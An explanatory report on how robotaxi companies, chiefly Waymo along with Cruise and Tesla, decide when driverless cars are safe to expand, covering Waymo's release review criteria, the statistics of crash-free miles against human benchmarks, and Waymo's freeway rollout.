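Slower expansion would have put the flaw in fewer cars, but would not necessarily have exposed it before someone was hurt. A test in which a dummy ended up under the car might have revealed it without any driving on public roads, so rapid growth is only part of the explanation.

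The misrepresentation is harder to attribute to bad luck. A regulator can let an operator expand in stages only if the regulator learns what happened in the previous stage. Waymo received the same permission on the same day in August and kept its permits.

### Tesla

Tesla began carrying invited riders in Austin in June 2025, in a small fleet of Model Y cars. An employee, whom the company called a safety monitor, sat in the front passenger seat and could stop the car. Tesla admitted the public at a stage when Waymo normally carries only its own staff. It expanded the Austin service area several times over the following months, with the monitors still on board.

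Waymo usually removes the human specialist in a small area first, then expands the area. Tesla kept a human monitor in place during its early expansion, which protected riders but made success harder to interpret. A trip without a crash may mean that the software drove well or that the monitor stepped in, and only a record of interventions can show which. NASA's engineers had a similar problem with the X-56A, whose control system hid the speed at which the aircraft would have fluttered on its own.

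In January 2026 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced that the company had started giving rides in Austin with no monitor in the car. Only a few cars ran this way at first, alongside others that still had monitors. This was cautious, since any flaw would affect few trips. Tesla had not published a safety case or a count of interventions that would let outsiders judge whether the cars were ready. It reported crashes to the federal regulator, as the law requires, but had its descriptions of them withheld as confidential.

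Tesla's cars rely on cameras and don't need the detailed maps that Waymo makes before opening a city. Skipping the mapping stage saves months in each city, but it also removes a period in which specialists drive the same streets repeatedly and can notice what the software gets wrong. Eran Ofir, whose company Imagry sells driving software that works without such maps, told Smart Cities Dive that mapped systems may struggle in winter storms, while Tesla's software takes cues from all the objects around it. Ofir has a commercial interest in that view, and other experts disagree, pointing out that Tesla's driver-assistance systems still require a person to watch the road.

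## What evidence does Waymo require before it approves a wider deployment?

Waymo reviews a release against twelve criteria, ranging from cybersecurity to predicted crash rate, and a group of its executives decides whether to approve it. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes this process, and all nine of its authors work for Waymo.

The car industry's standard definition of safety is "absence of unreasonable risk". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and it is unreasonable if society would find it unacceptable in the circumstances. The definition sets no numerical limit, so Waymo has to decide how much risk is unreasonable.

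### One approval from start to finish

According to its *Safe to Deploy*, Waymo holds a readiness review before it introduces safety-relevant software, a new area or a new vehicle model. It also holds one before it removes the specialists from its cars. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) says that this change gets the most detailed analysis. Each review covers a particular vehicle, software version, operational design domain (ODD), set of cities and fleet size.

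Waymo sets or reconfirms a target for each criterion before each round of evaluation, so that nobody can choose a target after seeing the result. Each criterion has an owner, a specialist who runs its tests and proposes what result is good enough. A steering committee of senior technical and managerial staff reviews these proposals, and the Safety Board approves or changes them. The board consists of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams, and it also made a recall decision in June 2026.

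When the release is ready for review, each owner writes a report on it and presents the findings. The steering committee considers all the reports together and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board then decides whether to approve the release, how quickly to install it, how many miles the fleet may drive with it, and how to divide those miles among cities.

Waymo then installs the release in stages while staff check whether the cars perform as predicted. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes an approval as a prediction about future driving, which monitoring later confirms or contradicts. Similarly, the X-29's engineers predicted the loads for the next manoeuvre, then compared the flight results with their predictions.

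### The twelve criteria

The criteria fall into rough groups by the evidence they use:

| Kind of evidence | Criteria | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and engineering checks | System safety, cybersecurity, verification and validation, conservative severity estimates, risk management | Whether engineers have found the foreseeable causes of harm, dealt with them and tested the remedies |
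| Scenario tests | Collision avoidance testing, high-severity assessment | How the software handles dangerous situations |
| Predicted rates | Predicted collision risk, impeded progress | How often the cars would crash or get in the way |
| Rule compliance | Rules of the road | How often the cars would break traffic law |
| Field monitoring | Field safety | Whether staff can spot new problems and act on them |
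| All of the above | Interactions with vulnerable road users | How the cars behave near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |

In the hazard analysis, engineers list what could go wrong, from a failed sensor to a passenger misusing the car. They estimate how likely each cause is and the worst harm it could plausibly do, then work to reduce any risk that exceeds a target. They also judge software bugs by the worst harm they could plausibly do. If a simulated car brushes a traffic cone, for example, the engineers would have to ask whether the same bug could make it hit a person. Any risk that remains above "very low" after this work becomes an "escalated issue", with a deadline for resolving it.

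Several of these criteria measure whether staff have done the work properly and completely, rather than how well the car drives. Such checks are useful, but a team can complete every planned analysis and still overlook a hazard. Gulfstream's safety review board approved the G650's test plan about six months before the crash at Roswell.

For rule compliance, engineers translate traffic laws into testable requirements. They check the software in groups of scenarios, compare its predicted violation rates with targets, and read a sample of individual events. For field safety, they assess the monitoring programme before the release. Webb and colleagues describe on-call engineers who can take all or part of the fleet out of service at any hour.

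### Collision avoidance against an attentive driver

Some collisions begin with another person's mistake, such as running a red light. Waymo tests how well its software handles these emergencies by comparing it with a simulated human driver in the same situations. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the method.

The simulated driver is a model called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". It is always sober and always looking at the danger, which no real driver manages, because everyone sometimes glances at a dashboard or reaches for something. Researchers fitted its response time to recordings of real drivers who were watching the road when a conflict began:

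t = a + bT

Here t is the response time, T is how long the surprising event takes to unfold, and a and b are constants. T is small when a child runs out from behind a van, and larger when a car drifts slowly out of its lane. Waymo uses a lower value of a for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, which shortens the modelled response time and makes the test harder to pass. Kusano and colleagues do not give the values, but a difference of 0.2 seconds, for example, would let a driver at 30 miles per hour start braking 2.7 metres earlier.

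The simulation then tries braking alone, braking while swerving left, and braking while swerving right, and keeps the response with the best outcome. A human driver would have to choose one without knowing how it would turn out. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, the model eliminated 84 percent of the serious-injury risk when it replaced the driver responding to someone else's mistake. The model is therefore a demanding benchmark for this kind of emergency.

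Waymo counts collisions and, separately, collisions likely to cause serious injury. A collision between vehicles belongs to the second group if the estimated chance of a serious injury is at least 5 percent. The threshold is 1.5 percent for child pedestrians and 10 percent for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

The software has to do at least as well as the model on both counts within each group of similar scenarios, but not in every scenario. Suppose the model crashes in 30 of a group's 200 scenarios. The software could avoid 12 of those crashes, have 8 that the model avoided, and still pass with 26. Kusano and colleagues argue that beating the model every time is not feasible, partly because the model is always scored on the best of its three manoeuvres. Scoring each group separately keeps good results with cars from offsetting bad results with cyclists.

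Scenarios that are impossible or too easy would make the comparison meaningless, because the software and the model would get the same result. The engineers therefore slow down and speed up the model's reactions and check whether its crash rate changes. If the rate doesn't change enough, they add more scenarios to the group.

### Adding scenarios for a new city

When Waymo prepared to remove the specialists in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, it started with the scenarios it had used in the suburb of Chandler. It dropped those involving roundabouts, which the new areas did not have, and looked for conditions that the Chandler scenarios did not cover.

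Waymo's cars had encountered eight to nine times as many pedestrians in the new areas. Scenes with more than 20 pedestrians in ten seconds were 50 times as common in San Francisco as in Chandler, and people on scooters and skateboards passed close to the cars at speed 17 times as often in the new areas. Engineers staged new scenarios on a closed course, including a person breaking away from a crowd and another jumping out of the back of a double-parked truck. The final set had more than 13,000 scenarios. The engineers ran them all again with simulated light fog, because the new operational design domain (ODD) included it.

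To check how well the existing scenarios covered such events, the engineers reviewed 419 simulated collisions. In each case, a specialist had taken over the car on a real road, and the simulation indicated that it would otherwise have been in a collision that someone else started. The scenarios did not cover 106 of the collisions, or 25 percent. Many of these 106 involved vehicles leaving driveways or parking spaces in unexpected ways.

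Kusano and colleagues conclude that the set already covered most situations, and they added the missing ones. But a systematic search had missed one in four situations, which is a good reason to keep specialists in the cars for a while in a new city. They don't report the share missing from the next batch of events, which would be a better measure of coverage.

The method also depends on the simulator. Before each driverless launch, Waymo repeats about 70 scenarios on a track, with mannequins in place of pedestrians and cyclists. The simulator has to produce at least as many collisions as the track does, so that its errors fall on the cautious side. This is a better check than the AW609 team had on its simulator, which did not predict the oscillations that destroyed the aircraft. But Waymo can run these tests only with soft targets that a car can hit harmlessly, so they provide less evidence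 about fast collisions between vehicles.

The test also leaves out sensor failures and dangers that the car creates itself. It covers responses to other drivers' mistakes, so a perfect score would be little evidence that a Waymo will avoid driving into a construction zone.

### Predicting collisions

Before its cars drive any driverless miles with the new release, Waymo also predicts how many collisions of each severity they would have per million miles and compares the result with a rate for human drivers in similar conditions.

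One method is to replay recordings of earlier drives with the new software in control. Another is to let the new software drive on public roads with a specialist on board and simulate only what would have happened after each takeover. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) calls this second kind of simulation counterfactual, or "what if", simulation. It addresses the problem that made Tesla's rides with safety monitors hard to interpret.

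Suppose Waymo's cars drive 2 million miles with specialists and have 3 collisions. The specialists take over 500 times, and simulations indicate that 5 of those events would have ended in a collision:

(3 + 5) / 2 = 4 collisions per million miles

If the human rate is 5, the software looks better. But this result depends on the simulation's assumptions about how other people would have reacted. If the simulated people brake too readily, and 10 of the 500 events would have ended in a collision, the rate is 6.5 and the software looks worse, even though only 1 percent of the takeovers changed from a near miss to a crash.

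Webb and colleagues acknowledge "a fair degree of uncertainty" about how people would react and about the human benchmark. Drivers differ greatly, crash databases record severity in different ways, and there can be little data for a particular kind of road. Waymo therefore also considers how confident it is in the comparison, whether the new software does better than the previous release, and how the new software behaves in particular kinds of interaction. Crash statistics provide a more direct test after deployment.

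### Rare severe crashes

An average collision rate can improve while a rare, deadly fault gets worse. If a release prevents 100 scraped bumpers and causes one fatal crash, the total number of collisions still falls by 99. Breaking the rate down by severity helps, but the most severe crashes are too rare to estimate their rate reliably.

The high-severity assessment therefore covers individual situations that could badly injure someone. Reviewers check whether the tests include the foreseeable situations, how the software performs in them, and how often testing reveals new ones. They consider dangers caused by other people as well as those caused by the car.

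The rate at which the cars encounter new kinds of dangerous situation is a sensible measure of how many remain undiscovered. If they encountered none in the last million miles, there are probably fewer left to find than if they encountered twenty. But this holds only for the conditions in which they drove those miles.

Engineers prioritize situations that occur often. Favarò and colleagues (2025) give the cut-off as ">X% per grouping", with the letter X in place of a number.

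### Getting in the way

A robotaxi that stops whenever it is unsure may avoid many collisions and still be a hazard. To assess impeded progress, Waymo predicts how often and for how long its cars will stop or slow down improperly. It distinguishes between stops that a car can recover from by itself and "strandings", in which someone has to fetch the car. It sets target rates for trouble near high-speed roads, delays to other vehicles, cars that need recovery, and collisions that a badly placed car might cause.

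These targets depend on the size of the fleet, because more cars cause more blockages. Many blockages can also happen at once, as in the San Francisco fog of 2023. A yearly average can look harmless even if most of the blockages happen on one foggy morning, when they could delay ambulances.

### Four ways to limit the risk of an approval

The Safety Board can approve a release while restricting its use. Favarò and colleagues (2025) describe four ways to do this.

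Waymo can choose which conditions to include in the operational design domain (ODD). If the evidence supports driving in light fog but not denser fog, Waymo can approve the release for light fog only. The car must then recognise when the fog has become too thick and stop somewhere safe, so a stricter ODD can mean fewer dangerous miles but more stopped cars.

Waymo can also introduce the release gradually, across the fleet and within each city. It writes the rollout plan in advance and monitors more closely at the start. A gradual rollout works best for catching faults that appear quickly. A fault that appears once in several million miles could easily go unnoticed until every car has the new software.

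A third limit is the maximum number of miles the fleet may drive. Suppose Waymo predicts one serious crash per 10 million miles, but the true rate is one per 2 million. Over 1 million miles, the mistake adds an average of 0.4 serious crashes:

1/2 − 1/10 = 0.4

Over 50 million miles, it adds 20.

Finally, Waymo can divide the permitted miles unevenly among its cities. Favarò and colleagues give the example of two cities with different rainfall. The same ODD may allow rain up to a certain intensity in both, but cars in the wetter city will encounter it more often. Suppose driving in rain is three times as risky as driving in the dry. If it rains during 5 percent of miles in City A and 20 percent in City B, their average risks, relative to dry driving, are:

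City A: 0.95 + 0.05 × 3 = 1.10

City B: 0.80 + 0.20 × 3 = 1.40

If Waymo has underestimated the danger and rain is ten times as risky, City A's figure rises to 1.45, while City B's doubles to 2.80. Giving City A more of the miles therefore reduces both the known risk from rain and the extra risk if Waymo's estimate is too low.

The drawback is that Waymo learns little about rain from its cars in City A. A flight-test team eventually has to fly the demanding test points to clear them, and Waymo has to drive in heavier rain somewhere before it can confidently approve service in those conditions. It can do so with specialists on board, but this makes testing slower and more expensive.

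Waymo also checks whether its staff are ready for the change, for example whether they could respond to incidents on freeways as well as city streets. It may add a special review for a new set of sensors or a new model of car, and the sixth-generation Ojai vans in Denver had both.

### The unpublished targets

Favarò and colleagues name the twelve criteria but give none of the numerical targets. They argue that the industry and regulators should eventually agree on minimum standards, but first need to agree on what to measure. They cite other Waymo papers that explain how the company sets some targets. Webb and colleagues withhold the collision avoidance scenarios and metrics because, they say, these are proprietary.

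The first reason has some merit, because a published number for "impeded progress" would mean little if each company counted stops differently. But Waymo could publish its own targets without waiting for the rest of the industry. Without those targets, outsiders cannot tell a strict review from a lenient one, since both could use the same twelve criteria. They also cannot check that Waymo set its targets in advance and kept to them.

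Aviation shows that such limits can be published, at least where engineers agree on the measurements. Anyone can read that a US military aircraft without a strength test may start at no more than 40 percent of its limit load, or that an airliner needs a 15 percent speed margin against flutter. These numbers partly reflect judgement too, but people outside the company can argue about them.

### Combining the evidence

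Waymo's Safety Board combines the twelve results through what Favarò and colleagues call "qualitative aggregation", rather than adding them into a single score. They say a fully numerical total is not currently achievable for such different sources of harm. It is hard to see, for example, how anyone would add the risk of a cyberattack to a score from simulated emergencies.

No criterion automatically outranks the others, and a single poor result rarely decides whether Waymo approves a release. A single event can still block a release or restrict cars already in service, and both have reportedly happened. In 2023, Favarò and colleagues wrote that missing a target "will delay the approval process" and prompt engineers to investigate. These statements are compatible if a missed target forces a discussion but does not automatically prevent approval.

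Kusano and colleagues describe a case in which this flexibility seems reasonable. A new release had more simulated collisions than its predecessor in one group of pedestrian scenarios, although it still met the target. The engineers found that the older software had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new software braked earlier and harder. They judged the new behaviour more cautious and made no further changes. A rule against any increase in collisions could have favoured the older software despite its close passes.

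The same freedom allows a team to explain away a result it should take seriously. Gulfstream's engineers also had a plausible explanation for the G650's second roll. Setting targets in advance makes this harder, because someone has to justify any exception, but does not prevent it.

Other companies also rely on judgement. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with nine people who work on automated driving at nine companies in Sweden, China, Germany, Britain, Japan and Belgium. The interviewees combined requirements, measurements, benchmarks and engineering experience to decide whether they had tested enough. None had a universal threshold for moving to the next stage.

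One interviewee described releasing software in phases, with a mileage target for each. Another, whose company also used performance and coverage measures, said it was hard to know how much road testing was enough. A third stressed the need to set requirements before a test campaign, as Waymo does with its targets. Two said limited time and resources affected how much they tested. Song and colleagues report that such limits can force teams to accept known weaknesses.

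The sample is only nine, and the researchers recruited seven of them through existing contacts. They also relied on what people told them and did not inspect the companies' tests. The study makes it more plausible that Waymo's reliance on judgement is normal in the industry, but no more plausible that the judgement is good. Nobody in the study had a generally effective way to decide when a car is "safe enough".

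### Who checks the decision

Everyone who approves a release works for Waymo, which earns money by expanding, but the company has some internal safeguards. Its safety case is a structured argument that its methods keep risk acceptable. Certified safety experts who are independent of the people who developed and run those methods lead the team that writes it. The team must record limitations and counterarguments alongside each claim. The owners of the methods then check the text for accuracy, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias.

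Waymo says this arrangement balances outside safety practice with detailed knowledge of how the company works. An outsider without that knowledge might not notice that a simulation had left out something important. But the extra reviewer checks the safety case, which covers the approval method in general. Favarò and colleagues do not describe an independent reviewer who can overrule the Safety Board on a particular release.

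Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case and remote assistance programmes against industry standards and best practice. The audits, which took several months, are better evidence of a sound process than Waymo's own assurance, but auditing the safety case programme is different from independently deciding whether a particular release is ready for a particular city.

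## How much do miles driven in old conditions prove about new ones?

Crash-free miles are direct evidence only about the conditions in which a fleet drove them. They can raise confidence in a new city, road type or software version only if there is a separate reason to think the new conditions are no more dangerous. How much they help depends mostly on how strong that reason is.

### The rule of three

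Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a single event of some kind, such as a death. The true rate could still be above zero, because even dangerous cars can have a lucky run. If events happen independently at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is:

P(no events) = e^(−rn)

To find the highest rate that is still plausible, statisticians usually set this chance at 5 percent:

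e^(−rn) = 0.05

rn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

r ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, after n miles with no events, the 95 percent upper bound on the event rate is 3/n per mile. At any higher rate, fewer than one fleet in 20 would drive n miles without an event.

According to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator, there were 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025. To show that its death rate is no higher than that, a fleet would have to drive this far without a death:

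3 / (1.10 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 273 million miles

A single death would raise the requirement to about 430 million miles. The rule also assumes that events are independent, which overstates the evidence from a fleet whose cars all run the same software. Ten cars passing the same roadworks on one night are closer to one test than ten.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. Using the 2013 death rate, which was almost the same as today's, they calculated that the cars would need to drive 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before companies released their cars to the public.

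Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles by the end of June 2026, so the distance is now achievable. But it drove most of those miles while carrying paying passengers. Large fleets collect the evidence much faster than Kalra and Paddock expected, though they still collect most of it after the decision to deploy.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

Crashes that injure people are far more common than deaths, so a fleet can compare itself with human drivers much sooner. Waymo gives these rates for its 271.3 million miles:

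| Outcome | Waymo (per million miles) | Human drivers (per million miles) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The 95 percent figure depends on very few crashes. The published numbers imply that Waymo's cars were in about 3 serious-injury crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. A fleet that averages anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 such crashes over that distance could plausibly have had 3. The true reduction could be from about 85 to 99 percent, which is large even at the low end.

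Waymo's newest peer-reviewed comparison covers fewer miles but gives confidence intervals, the ranges of values that are reasonably compatible with the data. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) examined 56.7 million miles, driven up to January 2025. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96 percent fewer crashes with injuries than the human benchmark (95 percent confidence interval: 87 to 99 percent) and 91 percent fewer with an airbag deployment (76 to 98 percent). Its overall rates of injury, airbag and serious-injury crashes were also lower by more than chance could easily explain, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common.

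Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough for a statistical comparison. It includes them in "serious injury or worse".

### Matching the human benchmark

Comparing robotaxis with human drivers requires a benchmark, an estimate of how often people would crash in the same circumstances. Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A robotaxi with 4 injury crashes per million miles would therefore have about twice the benchmark rate in Phoenix but be below it in San Francisco.

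Waymo starts with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties it serves. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It then adjusts for where its cars drive within each county. Suppose people have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and drive equally far in both. Their average is 4. If a robotaxi fleet drives 80 percent of its miles downtown, the fair benchmark is higher:

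0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2

Waymo also has to use the same measure for its robotaxis and for human drivers. If two cars drive 100 miles each and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi company records how often its own vehicles crash, so the human benchmark must count crashed vehicles too. Counting crashes instead could make a robotaxi that is as safe as a human driver look almost twice as dangerous.

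Another adjustment accounts for crashes that people never report. Waymo uses a federal estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, which multiplies the injury crash rate for human drivers by about 1.5. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be smaller but still roughly 74 percent. Waymo doesn't adjust for underreporting of crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags.

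Human drivers crash more often late at night, but Waymo still can't match the comparison by time of day because the official mileage figures are annual averages. None of the cities in the comparison gets much snow, so it contains no evidence about how either Waymo or human drivers perform in a Denver winter.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, made an independent comparison. Its researchers removed robotaxi crashes that an ordinary driver would probably not have reported to the police, instead of adding unreported human crashes. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that this left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68 percent fewer than human drivers would have had. There were 81 percent fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure.

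The city results varied much more, from 76 percent lower in Phoenix to 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin. Collision Repair Mag reports that the Austin figure came from only about 555,000 miles. At Waymo's overall rate, its cars would average 0.7 crashes over that distance, so one crash more or less could reverse the result. Results from any newly opened city will be similarly uncertain at first because the cars will have driven few miles there.

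### How an average hides a new condition

Imagine a fleet that has driven 200 million miles on city streets, with 2 serious-injury crashes, and 5 million miles on freeways, with none. Its overall rate looks excellent:

2 / 205 ≈ 0.01 per million miles

This is about 95 percent below the human benchmark of 0.21. But the rule of three gives a much weaker result for freeways alone:

3 / 5 = 0.6 per million miles

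The freeway record is therefore compatible with a serious-crash rate nearly three times that of human drivers on city streets. The true rate could be far lower, even close to zero, but 5 million miles are too few to tell.

The average would barely change even if the danger were real and the fleet had ordinary luck. At 0.6 per million, the cars would average 3 serious crashes in their 5 million freeway miles. Adding those to the 2 on city streets gives:

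5 / 205 ≈ 0.024 per million miles

That is still 88 percent below the human rate. The fleet would look very safe to anyone who saw only the total, because city streets account for almost all the miles. The harm would become obvious only as freeway driving grew. This is a good reason to limit the size of the next stage by the miles driven in the new condition rather than by the fleet's total.

Freeways make the problem harder because people drive relatively safely on them. In *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (2025), Scanlon, McMurry and three Waymo colleagues cite federal figures for 2023 of 0.59 deaths per 100 million miles on freeways and 1.60 on other roads. By the rule of three, a fleet would need about 510 million death-free miles to show that it matches human drivers on freeways, compared with about 190 million on other roads.

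Scanlon and colleagues also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive on freeways for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement. The ranges reflect differences between five urban areas:

| True reduction in crashes | Miles needed for police-reported crashes | Miles needed for fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 21–75 million | 8.4–21.4 billion |
| 75% | 1.8–6.5 million | 0.7–1.9 billion |

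Minor and fatal crashes on freeways tend to happen in different ways, so a car's rate of minor crashes may be a poor guide to its rate of fatal ones, even though a few million miles can be enough to measure the minor ones. Scanlon and colleagues found that rear-end collisions made up 45 to 53 percent of police-reported freeway crashes but only 9 to 23 percent of fatal ones. Crashes with pedestrians made up at most 1 percent of the police-reported crashes and 9 to 21 percent of the fatal ones. A car could be very good at avoiding rear-end collisions and still respond badly to a person standing beside a broken-down vehicle.

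Waymo leaves freeways out of its comparison because it has driven too few miles on them, so its 82 and 95 percent figures are evidence only about city streets. The figures are also based only on crashes. Even if they had included freeways, they could not have shown that Waymo's cars were entering construction zones there, because the cars didn't hit anything.

### What earlier miles can add

The rule of three leaves out everything engineers knew before the first mile, including results from simulations, test tracks and other cities. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge. An assessor starts with a "prior", which gives a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it as evidence arrives. But few people can justify a complete prior, and when failures are rare, the answer can depend heavily on details the assessor more or less made up.

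Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others have developed a more cautious version called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only one or two beliefs that they can defend, such as 90 percent confidence that the system meets its design goal. Many priors fit those beliefs, and the method finds the one that leaves the assessor least confident after seeing the evidence. The resulting confidence is a guaranteed minimum as long as the stated beliefs are sound.

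In an example from *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), an assessor starts out 90 percent confident that self-driving cars have at most one hundredth of the death rate of human drivers. How many death-free miles would make the assessor 95 percent confident that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers?

In the worst case, the cars either only just meet the goal, at 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile, or are very slightly worse than human drivers, at about 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. Cars that were much worse would be easier to detect. The odds that the cars are good start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1, which is 95 percent. Each death-free mile raises the odds slightly, because good cars are a little more likely to complete it. The distance needed is:

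n = ln(19/9) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 69 million miles

This is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure, and the reduction comes entirely from the initial confidence. An assessor who starts out 10 percent confident would need 476 million miles, which is more than the rule of three requires. A company that wants to rely on high initial confidence therefore has to show where that confidence comes from.

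Now suppose the cars have driven those 69 million miles in City A and the company wants to open in City B. The assessor has to add another belief, about how likely it is that City B is no more dangerous for these cars than City A. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many further death-free miles the cars would need in City B:

| Confidence that City B is no worse | Further death-free miles needed in City B |
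|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

A doubt of only 1 percent adds 19 million miles to the driving required because the old record cannot remove it. The miles in City A are evidence against the cars being dangerous everywhere, but not against their being excellent in City A and dangerous in City B, because we would expect a clean record in City A in that case too.

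In the last row, City B needs more miles than City A did when the cars had no record. This is because the assessor began with strong confidence in the cars' design goal for City A, but has only a comparison with City A to rely on for City B. At 80 percent confidence, very large numbers of extra clean miles in City A eventually raise the requirement for City B even further, because they make it more plausible that City A suits the cars unusually well.

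An assessor who also has direct evidence about the new setting can do better. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that has driven through winter in one city and will now drive there in summer. The assessor is 80 percent confident, for each season separately, that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 driving scenarios. The assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no worse than winter, because difficult conditions make up 9 percent of summer scenarios and 14 percent of winter ones.

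With these made-up but reasonable numbers, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace about 120 summer ones, so an old test is worth roughly an eighth of a new one. If the car has also passed 200 summer scenarios, the 1,000 winter ones raise the assessor's confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 scenarios from 84 to 90 percent. Further winter tests add very little, because the remaining doubt is mostly about summer.

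Going from winter to summer means moving to easier conditions. Robotaxi companies usually expand from easier conditions to harder ones, as Waymo did from the Phoenix suburbs to San Francisco's fog and then to Denver. In these cases, the belief that the new setting is "no worse" is much harder to defend, so the old miles prove less about it.

The risk on freeways is easier to misjudge because human drivers crash less there. Software can fail at things that people find easy, such as recognising that a row of cones has closed a lane, so human crash statistics can't show whether freeways are more dangerous for a particular system.

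### When the software keeps changing

A new software version raises the same problem as a new city. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says it is difficult to draw firm conclusions from miles driven by earlier versions of Waymo's software and vehicles, because both change constantly (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The latest release may have a fault that no earlier one had.

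One reply is that most of the miles are recent. Waymo's total rose from 56.7 million at the end of January 2025 to 271.3 million at the end of June 2026, so its cars drove 79 percent of the miles in those last 17 months. The reduction in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections has also held steady, at 96 percent in both the earlier record and the longer one. If new releases often made the cars much more dangerous, this figure would probably have fallen. A single bad release could still go unnoticed in the average, just as freeway crashes could.

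Waymo also points out that safety researchers commonly group different versions of a technology. Studies of automatic emergency braking, for example, combine cars from several manufacturers. This is a sensible way to find out whether a technology has reduced crashes overall, but a poor way to find out whether the newest version is safe. Waymo accepts that these are separate questions. To judge whether a new version is safe, it relies on its review before each release, which includes a prediction of collision risk.

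A developer can also argue that each update is very unlikely to make the car worse, because engineers test it against the previous version. In Zhao and colleagues' example, 99 percent confidence in a new version reduces the requirement to 19 million further miles. But small doubts add up over a series of updates. If each of 20 updates independently has a 99 percent chance of being no worse than the one before, the chance that none of them made the car worse is:

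0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

This is close to the 80 percent case, where the cars would need about 170 million new miles. The calculation is somewhat pessimistic, since later improvements can make up for an earlier mistake. Zhao and colleagues also suggest that a simple backup system, such as one that stops the car safely, could keep the overall risk fairly constant while the main software changes. That argument depends on the backup recognising the danger, and having a backup did not help when Cruise's fallback manoeuvre dragged a pedestrian.

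The most convincing reply would be to measure each major release separately. By the rule of three, a release would need about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers on city streets:

3 / 0.21 ≈ 14 million miles

Waymo averaged about 12.6 million miles a month between February 2025 and June 2026. At that pace, the whole fleet running one release could cover this distance in about five weeks. Checking deaths would take nearly two years, and engineers would probably have replaced the software long before then. Waymo publishes its miles by city but not by software release, so outsiders cannot yet make even the five-week check.

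## Why did Waymo open freeways to riders and then withdraw from them?

Waymo opened freeways to riders in November 2025 because avoiding them made long trips slow and its engineers believed the cars could handle the hazards they had studied. It withdrew from freeways a year later because the cars were still driving into construction zones after two rounds of fixes.

### Twenty-two months of employee rides

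In May 2023 a YouTuber raced a Waymo against a Tesla over 21 miles of the Phoenix area. The Tesla used Interstate 10 and arrived in about 26 minutes, while the Waymo kept to city streets and took nearly 55, according to *Waymo is finally ready for freeway service* (Lee, 2025). Staying off freeways could also leave cars stuck. In April 2024 seven Waymos returning to their San Francisco depot came to a road closure, and the only way around it was a freeway they weren't allowed to use without a human driver. They stopped and blocked other drivers for up to half an hour, The Washington Times (2024) reported.

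A freeway is in some ways simpler than a city street because, as Lee points out, a car mostly has to stay in its lane and keep its distance, and it rarely meets a pedestrian. By 2013, Google's project had software that could do this under an employee's supervision. Removing the employee was much harder because, without one, the software also had to handle rare emergencies at high speed. A car at 65 miles per hour covers 29 metres every second. If it brakes firmly, at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 60 metres to stop, compared with 13 metres at 30 miles per hour, so it has to recognise a closed lane much earlier.

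In January 2024, Waymo announced in *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024) that it would run trips on Phoenix freeways with nobody at the wheel, at first only for employees. A spokesperson told Popular Science that the trips would begin within weeks. Waymo supported the decision with its driverless record on city streets and with millions of freeway miles that its cars and heavy trucks had driven with specialists on board. The truck miles were better evidence that the software could recognise what was ahead than that it could make a much lighter car respond well.

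Waymo began public freeway rides on November 12, 2025, in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. The employee stage had lasted about 22 months, compared with less than two months in Denver the following year.
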